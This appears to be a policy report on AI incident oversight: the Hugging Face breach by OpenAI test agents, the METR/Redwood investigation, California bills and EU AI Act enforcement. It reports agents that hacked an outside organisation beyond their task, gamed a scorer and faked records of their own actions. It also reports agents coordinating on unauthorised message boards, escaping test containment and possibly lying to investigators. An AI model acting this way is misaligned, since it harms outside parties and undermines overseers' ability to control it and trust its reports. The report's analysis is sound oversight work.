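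A wider duty to report could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because the time limit for reporting starts only when they discover one. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face, but its monitors weren't running on these tests. Under a reporting duty alone, a company that left its monitors off would have less to report. Legislators would therefore do better to combine OpenAI's duty to monitor with Arnold and Llerena's wider duty to report. Companies that volunteer information now attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, and compulsory reporting would reduce that disadvantage.

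Confidentiality is a harder trade-off. Reports may describe weaknesses that attackers could use, so companies will want to keep them secret. Arnold and Llerena accept this but object to state laws that restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, since the federal government is usually better placed to act on a threat to national security. They also want some information made public. After the breach, academics, sceptics and employees of rival labs quickly worked out which facts were missing from OpenAI's account, which they could not have done if it had been filed confidentially.

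The remaining option is to require more disclosure about unreleased models before anything goes wrong. SB 53 covers these models mainly by having large developers send Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty like this gives companies an incentive to assess less, unless the law sets a minimum standard for the assessments.

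In April 2026, three months before the breach, Charnock and colleagues proposed four questions that would produce more specific answers. Two of them cover which behaviours a developer monitors and what safeguards surround its internal models. If OpenAI had answered these truthfully and completely in June, it would have disclosed that it was running hacking tests with reduced safeguards and without its usual monitors, and a regulator could have asked why. The question about how internal models differ in capability from public ones would also have led OpenAI to disclose the research prototype, which no system card would have covered.

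But Charnock and colleagues focus mainly on models that do privileged work inside a company, while the prototype was taking a test. A developer could argue that testing a model isn't deploying it, so a rule for internal deployment would need to cover training and evaluation explicitly.

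## An outside investigation on the company's terms: METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The most revealing account of the Hugging Face breach came from three researchers whom OpenAI let into its offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and whether they might escape human control. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control models that may be working against their developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under. It was published on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

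METR had already proposed that companies log every case in which an agent clearly defies its developer's intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood for the analysis. They settled its scope on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

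### What OpenAI provided

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all. It gave them about 1.2 million entries from the message board its agents had used to communicate with one another, and some 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records.

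The records improved over the course of the investigation. OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the selection gave no way to tell what it left out. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for any agent that had accessed the message board. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

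This is a good check, but it compares one set of OpenAI's records with another. The investigators couldn't search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI assured them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed nothing to contradict that. They also couldn't run the unreleased research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

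### The terms

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together and whether the test itself had contributed. METR had proposed close equivalents of the first six in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was sensible because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and this pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. The question also suited OpenAI, since the answer put some of the blame on the test.

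The investigation covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later, so in effect it covered a single week. It left out the warning signs OpenAI staff had noticed in late May, the unauthorised message boards agents had been using during training since May, and the part of the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

They also agreed not to assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or how well the company had investigated it and planned to prevent another. Three topics from METR's earlier post were also missing: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

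OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had made no important cuts beyond those they marked. One marked cut concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication and didn't check its claims.

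### What the public learned

OpenAI had already revealed the message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference. In July, it had described models looking for the answers to a test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Those who joined recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the other agents.

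About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' own actions. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. In every explanation of the tampering that they saw, the agents were targeting the scorer, not OpenAI's staff. That complicates the question of whether SB 53 required a report, because lawyers could argue either way about whether deceiving a developer's scoring program counts as deceiving the developer.

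In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the outside report far more startling than OpenAI's and close to what people worried about AI had long predicted. OpenAI's report had disappointed the blogger because it mostly confirmed known facts and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture.

However, the public still couldn't learn from the investigation about the company's decisions, including who had seen the warnings in May and why testing continued. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but hadn't really discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures". The terms also stopped the investigators from following at least one lead about the agents. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain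 why they took orders from one another, but how training had shaped them was out of scope.

Some of the uncertainty came from the difficulty of reading the records rather than from OpenAI's terms, and a state investigator with a subpoena would have had the same trouble. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had attacked Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

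### Levels of access

Outsiders can study a developer with anything from an ordinary user account to a court order. The table compares the main kinds of access with what METR and Redwood had.

| Kind of access | What an outsider can learn | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Public use of a model | How the released version behaves | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Deeper testing access | How a model behaves before release, or with fewer safeguards | None for the research model |
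| Documents and logs | What models did and what staff recorded | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied, some on request |
| Interviews | What staff knew, and what the records mean | Nine researchers, on the agents and the data |
| Power to compel | What the company would rather keep to itself | None |

An outsider can have one of the later kinds of access without the earlier ones. METR and Redwood read the research model's private reasoning but could never query the model. The government testers who probed Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards were given special versions of the software to attack, but no comparable set of internal logs.

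The power to compel matters most when a company doesn't want to cooperate, because it lets the investigator decide which documents to read and whom to question. But it can be slow. The three researchers, with no legal power, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within a month, far more than California's attorney general says his subpoenas had produced by November. A company that expects a lawsuit has a strong reason to hand over as little as it can. The state can then ask a judge to order the company to hand over more, which METR could not do.

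### Why accept such terms?

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. OpenAI could cut passages, and if it disliked the conclusions, it could end the arrangement or refuse access next time.

The last of these threats is probably the most serious, because the company never has to make it. Researchers who study unreleased models depend on developers for future access, and they know this as they write. There is little sign that this softened these findings, which were embarrassing. OpenAI also extended the inquiry when it could have let it end after two days. But it had less need to influence the findings once the scope excluded its own conduct.

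The investigators argued for accepting the terms because outsiders should come in early, and they called the exercise an "excellent precedent". If they had refused in July, there would presumably have been no outside inquiry for months, and by then records might have been lost and memories faded. They also secured the right to publish the terms. Otherwise, readers might have taken silence about OpenAI's safeguards to mean that the investigators had examined them and found nothing wrong. Under these terms, the report provides good evidence about the agents but almost none about the people in charge of them. The precedent is mixed, because other companies can now offer the same restricted scope and call it normal.

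### Research without permission

Researchers who would rather not ask the company can test a public model through an ordinary account, but the developer may ban them for breaking its terms of service, or even sue. In 2024, academics and other researchers proposed a "safe harbor", under which companies would promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith, provided they reported flaws responsibly. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that many speakers at a workshop supported such protections, along with common standards and terminology for evaluations.

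OpenAI and Anthropic have since run bounty programmes that pay selected researchers to bypass particular safeguards. These are useful, but the company picks the participants and the target, so they do little for a researcher whose questions are unwelcome. A full safe harbor wouldn't have exposed the Hugging Face breach either, because the model mainly responsible was never available to the public and the evidence was in OpenAI's internal logs.

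Europe's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. Researchers who want to study the systemic risks of a social network, for example, apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, but it can't choose the researcher. The procedure suits planned studies better than emergencies, and it gives no general right to inspect a frontier AI developer's training runs or internal tests.

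### Audits and the shortage of auditors

A compulsory audit would at least stop a company from refusing all inspection. As amended in July 2025, SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. Auditors would have had access to whatever they reasonably needed, and the attorney general would have received the results. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the audits would have started only in 2030, to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the final vote. The committee later wrote that the bill had changed "to address opposition concerns".

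Earlier versions of three other California bills from 2025, two on chatbots and one on health care, also called for audits. None of these requirements had become law by July 2026, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed the subject in *SB 813* (2026). The committee quoted a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They wrote that the field had no full set of standards for audits or auditors' conduct, and too few resources for such complex work.

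They had a point, because three specialists with OpenAI's cooperation and a great deal of AI assistance needed six days to understand roughly one week of a single incident. But the argument is also circular, since few people will train for a profession whose services nobody has to buy. California has started with the supply of auditors, which SB 813 and AB 1405 aim to increase. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that Newsom signed both bills in September. The version of SB 813 before the committee in July had a seven-member commission write the standards and set procedures for suspending auditors with conflicts of interest. The Chamber objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every field that uses AI.

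Funding is another difficulty. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) describes evaluators as auditing systems on behalf of the companies that make them, and reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards of independence. METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment for work like the OpenAI inquiry, but it still needs money to pay its staff. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund through the Frontier Model Forum, which would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer but not on the industry as a whole.

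Anthropic has proposed rules that would avoid several of the restrictions OpenAI imposed. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's June 2026 plan would require developers to give an independent evaluator unredacted risk reports, access to their most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what it wanted, including any concerns about the company's conduct during the review. The developer would still choose and hire the evaluator, as developers will when Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028.

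A bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026 would take that choice away. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes AB 1, which would place "state-assigned embedded evaluators" inside large frontier developers. It would also:

- require developers to assess catastrophic risk before they use a frontier model internally, as well as before release
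- extend incident reporting to cases like the summer's losses of control, with a deadline of 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk
- let Cal OES issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information about an incident.

The bill would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research, whereas SB 53 uses revenue. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could therefore no longer escape the main duties. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the bill would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure.

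An evaluator already working at OpenAI in May 2026 might have heard about the unauthorised internet use when staff first noticed it, and could have asked what the company planned to do about it. That would depend on which systems and meetings the evaluator had access to. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share their outlook. The state would be recruiting evaluators from the same small group of experts that developers want to hire.

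Mowshowitz endorses AB 1, expecting legislators to fix some technical problems. He reports that the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, that Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor and that several OpenAI employees have welcomed the bill. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that legislators will take it up in the session that begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

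## The European Union's AI Act and the AI Office's first demands for information

The European Union already has a regulator, the AI Office, with much of the power that AB 1 would create in California. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from frontier developers, examine their models and require them to withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission can fine companies that don't cooperate.

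These powers enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that people can use for many tasks. The rules have applied since August 2025 to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The Act has no revenue test, so it can reach a company too small for California to fine.

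### What developers must produce, and for whom

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four basic duties for every developer. The developer must write technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, including evaluation results, which it need only hand over if the AI Office or a national authority asks. It must also tell businesses that build on the model enough about its capabilities and limits for them to use it properly and comply with the Act, though it can protect its trade secrets. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise and respect website owners' objections to the use of their work. Finally, it must publish a summary of the content it used to train the model.

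Developers that release a model's weights and technical details under a free licence do not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for businesses, unless the model has systemic risk. They still have to publish the training summary.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for that summary. Developers must break down their data by source, such as public datasets, licensed collections, web crawling, users and other AI models. For crawled data, they must list the top 10 percent of web domains by the amount of content taken, with a lighter rule for small companies. A developer therefore can't just write "publicly available online content", the kind of empty summary that Shen and colleagues feared. A large newspaper can probably find out whether a developer used its site, though the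 owner of a small blog probably can't. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists two further duties, to report serious incidents and to secure the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Developers must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related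 to AI Act obligations*.

| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Everyone |
| The model's capabilities and limits | Businesses that build on it |
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Notice of a model with systemic risk | The Commission |
| Serious incident reports | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
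| Safety framework and model report, under the Code of Practice | AI Office; sometimes a summary for the public |

Under the AI Act, the public learns where the training data came from but rather little about a model's dangers, while the regulator can ask for nearly everything. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish frameworks and risk summaries, but gives no official a right to see what they redact. A European who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon will probably learn more from the system card that California requires.

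### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in a few sentences. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns them into detailed steps, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

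Companies that accept the safety chapter write a framework, much as in California, and a confidential report on each model with systemic risk. The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, but a company that sends an interim version by then can submit the full report up to 15 working days later. The report covers the model, its risks and safeguards, and any reports from outside evaluators. The company must also justify its decision to release the model, so officials can examine its reasoning as well as its test scores. The company publishes a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, which leaves it a lot of discretion.

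The Code also sets deadlines for the first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

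Companies send updates at least every four weeks while an incident continues and a final report within 60 days of its end.

These categories are considerably broader than California's. They include serious cyberattacks even if nobody gets hurt, so the Hugging Face breach, which Cal OES found too minor to report, appears to require a report within five days. OpenAI, which has signed the Code, traced the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July if the rules cover a model under test.

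The public doesn't know whether OpenAI sent the AI Office a report. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, "We learned of it from a corporate blog." His complaint is weak evidence that OpenAI failed to report, because a confidential report would have gone to the AI Office, not members of Parliament. It does show how little even the politicians who wrote the law learn when reports are confidential.

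*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises more trust to companies that sign the Code, while other companies can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when setting fines. Meta must still obey the Act and show the Commission by some other means that it does so adequately.

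The Code isn't law, so the Commission, unlike California, can't fine signatories just for departing from their own frameworks. It can fine them only for breaking the Act. European developers therefore have less reason to water down their written promises, but the Commission has more to prove, because it must connect each broken promise to one of the Act's broad duties.

### From a question to a recall

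In the year before it had formal powers, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about their methods for assessing and reducing risk. The Commission describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and plans to continue them. When they don't resolve a concern, it can use its powers under four articles of the Act.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
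|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documentation and other information | It needs the information to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with outside experts if it wishes | Article 91 hasn't produced enough, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For measures to reduce a risk, an evaluation must first have raised serious concern |
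| 101 | Impose a fine | The company acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

The Commission can ask for the documents that the Act already requires and for anything else it needs to assess compliance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). It can then test the model itself (European Commission, *Article 92*). A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by alerting the AI Office to a systemic risk.

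The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, sets out how this works. Access can cover a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logs that would reveal what the testers were doing. METR and Redwood had nothing like this at OpenAI. A European evaluator could ask for the model under Article 92 and the records under Article 91, and the company could be fined for refusing either request.

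The Commission also chooses the experts, whereas Illinois will let developers hire their own auditors. The Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object that an expert isn't independent or qualified, but the Commission decides.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the Commission can require a company to comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which concerns representatives in Europe. Oddly, the clause doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To make a company fix a poor risk assessment, the Commission would have to evaluate the model first, restrict or withdraw it, or rely on the threat of a fine. It could also settle the matter by making the company's own offer of improvements legally binding.

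A recall would work for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but nobody can retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The Next Web mentions Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that developers ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol on one coding leaderboard.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including a ban on putting a model on the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if it finds on first examination that a company has broken the Act and that there is an urgent risk of serious damage. California has no comparable power under SB 53. A company might well challenge such an order in court, because Articles 91 to 93 of the Act contain no separate power to order interim measures and the Commission added it in a procedural regulation.

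Fines take longer because the Commission must first open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to answer. The answer can be up to 50 pages long, plus supporting documents. The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. A new request for information restarts that period, but the total normally can't exceed ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

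### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 101*, this maximum applies to a company that gives the Commission misleading answers as well as to one that ignores its safety duties. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for companies that withhold information or access, but the official text has no such tier.

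Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion, which implies a turnover above €300 billion. A euro is worth more than a dollar, so California would need to prove over 9,000 violations of SB 53, each fined at the $1 million maximum, to reach the same sum.

The gap is smaller for smaller companies but doesn't disappear. The 3 percent ceiling exceeds the fixed €15 million only when turnover is above €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €400 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, or 3.75 percent of its turnover, while California couldn't fine a company of roughly that size at all. For fast-growing companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the ceiling will probably rise during an investigation, because it depends on the latest full year's turnover.

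Actual fines are likely to be much lower, since they must be proportionate to the gravity and duration of the offence. They are also unlikely to come soon. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act. Under that act, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but it fined none of them in the first year. Christoph thinks the proceedings themselves made platforms take compliance more seriously.

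American politics may also make the Commission cautious. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". In a letter, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its AI powers "with confidence and resolve" anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

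### The people available to do it

Before the powers took effect, many people doubted that the AI Office had enough staff to use them. On 18 May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups told the Commission in a letter that its staffing plans didn't match the scale of the work. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, and Touzet put the number working on enforcement at about 35.

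The Commission gives somewhat larger figures. An official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 people in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports similar figures from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

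These numbers are mostly consistent with the critics' view. The AI safety team has 38 people, and the first round of requests went to more than 30 companies, so there is roughly one safety specialist per company. Reconstructing an incident, as METR and Redwood had to do at OpenAI, is also far harder than reading a questionnaire. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

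According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who specialises in the safety and verification of AI systems. It has also opened channels for complaints from the public, downstream businesses and people who work with developers.

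Touzet would concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible, and access also matters most at those companies. The Next Web reported that in the months before August, the AI Office and its evaluators had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. They could only request access then and can now compel it, but a small team still has to decide what to test and understand the results.

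### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Mätzler had seen the AI Office take a very cooperative approach until then. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

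More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests for information, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission didn't name them. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026). A request doesn't mean that the Commission suspects a company of wrongdoing, though it can lead to a formal investigation.

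Sending so many requests at once lets the AI Office compare developers' answers. If most developers can describe how they isolate a model during dangerous tests and one can't, the weak answer stands out. But it also leaves a small team with a lot to read.

On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen said that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered security, among other topics, including whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape. Five days later, in Dublin, Virkkunen listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. These topics cover OpenAI's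 safeguards, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess.

Virkkunen named no companies in Dublin. On the same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the Euronews report, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. Incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request can lead to a fine, so a company has less freedom to choose which facts to share.

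It is unclear when the two companies first heard from the AI Office. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests to October, but Virkkunen's description of the first round seems to fit both companies, so they may also have received questions in August. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether any victims were in the EU.

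Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. By 6 December, the Commission had announced no proceedings or fines. The public has not seen the questions or the answers, so it cannot judge how candid the companies were.

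### Does the Act cover a model that nobody can buy?

The incidents happened during testing, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. On this reading, the research prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face wasn't legally a general-purpose AI model, since OpenAI never meant to release it. Lawyers made this objection in October, according to Constantin.

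The Commission could point out that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, which would have little effect if the duty applied only after release. Developers must also notify the Commission while they are still building a model with systemic risk, so the Act evidently applies before the model is sold. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

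A company could reply that both provisions still assume an eventual release. It might have to assess the dangers of development for a model it plans to sell, but a prototype it never releases would be exempt. This reading reconciles Article 55 with the exemption fairly naturally, but it would give a developer fewer duties for a model it considered too dangerous to release than for one it considered safe enough to sell.

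The Commission may also be able to apply the Act to models that developers use internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. If OpenAI's staff in Europe used an unreleased model as a coding assistant, the Act could well apply. It is less clear whether the Act applies to a model being tested for hacking ability, because nobody has started using it for work.

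The research exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents did reach the real world, but OpenAI intended to keep its test in a closed environment, so an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

The Commission's position is strongest where a model was already for sale, because a developer's duty to assess and reduce a model's risks continues after customers have it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face attack, so the strength of the case may depend on which agents used Sol and whether it was on the EU market at the time.

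The Commission's power to request information is probably more legally secure than its power to fine. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in Europe, and the Commission can request any information it needs to check whether they comply with the Act. How a company contains its models during tests is some evidence of how well it manages risk in general. To fine a company for the breaches themselves, the Commission would have to identify a specific duty that covered those models when they escaped. If the courts accepted the companies' reading of the Act, the AI Office could not penalise careless testing of a model that never reached the market, even if the model attacked someone in Europe.

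## Can the states enforce their laws? The xAI lawsuit and the federal government

No developer seems to have gone to court to stop SB 53. The main legal threat to it comes from a lawsuit over another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, now owned by SpaceX, argues that this requirement is unconstitutional. If the federal courts agree on broad grounds, other disclosure laws could be struck down too. President Trump's administration wants to replace state AI laws with a single national standard, which Congress hasn't passed.

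### xAI's case against AB 2013

AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems offered to Californians since January 2022 by developers of any size, but exempts some security, aviation and defence systems. The summary must address twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and how and why it cleaned them. The summary must be "high-level", but the law doesn't define how much detail that requires.

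xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. In its motion for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend enforcement while the case continues, xAI asked the court to stop Bonta and his staff from enforcing the act. It made three constitutional claims.

xAI claims that California is violating its right to free speech by forcing it to talk about how it builds its Grok models. It also claims that the details of its training data are trade secrets, so forcing it to publish them takes its property without compensation. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), xAI argued in its reply on appeal that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. Finally, xAI claims that the law is too vague for a company to know whether it has complied.

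California answers that the summaries contain ordinary facts about a product, which help people compare AI systems and judge where their biases or limitations come from. The state also says that the law requires only general descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a particular trade secret it would have to reveal.

The trade-secret claim depends on what a company could reasonably have expected to keep private. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks it could help xAI that the law reaches back to 2022 and covers some models trained before it existed. But OpenAI and Anthropic have posted fairly general summaries. If the attorney general accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that compliance destroys the value of its secrets. xAI has also posted its own disclosure, which names broad categories such as public internet data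 and third-party material.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction on 4 March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* describes this as the first federal ruling upholding a state AI transparency law. That slightly overstates the ruling, because Bernal decided only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

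He found the vagueness claim less persuasive. He conceded that "high-level summary" isn't especially clear, but the law follows it with a list of required topics. xAI had objected that the law didn't define "dataset", but it used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In its opening brief, it argued that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", which isn't enough, and that Bernal had speculated about the state finding a better one later (MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026)). California replied that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in giving the public information, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports.

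Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court hadn't ruled by 28 November. Bernal has paused the case in his own court, and AB 2013 remains in force.

### When a government may compel a company to speak

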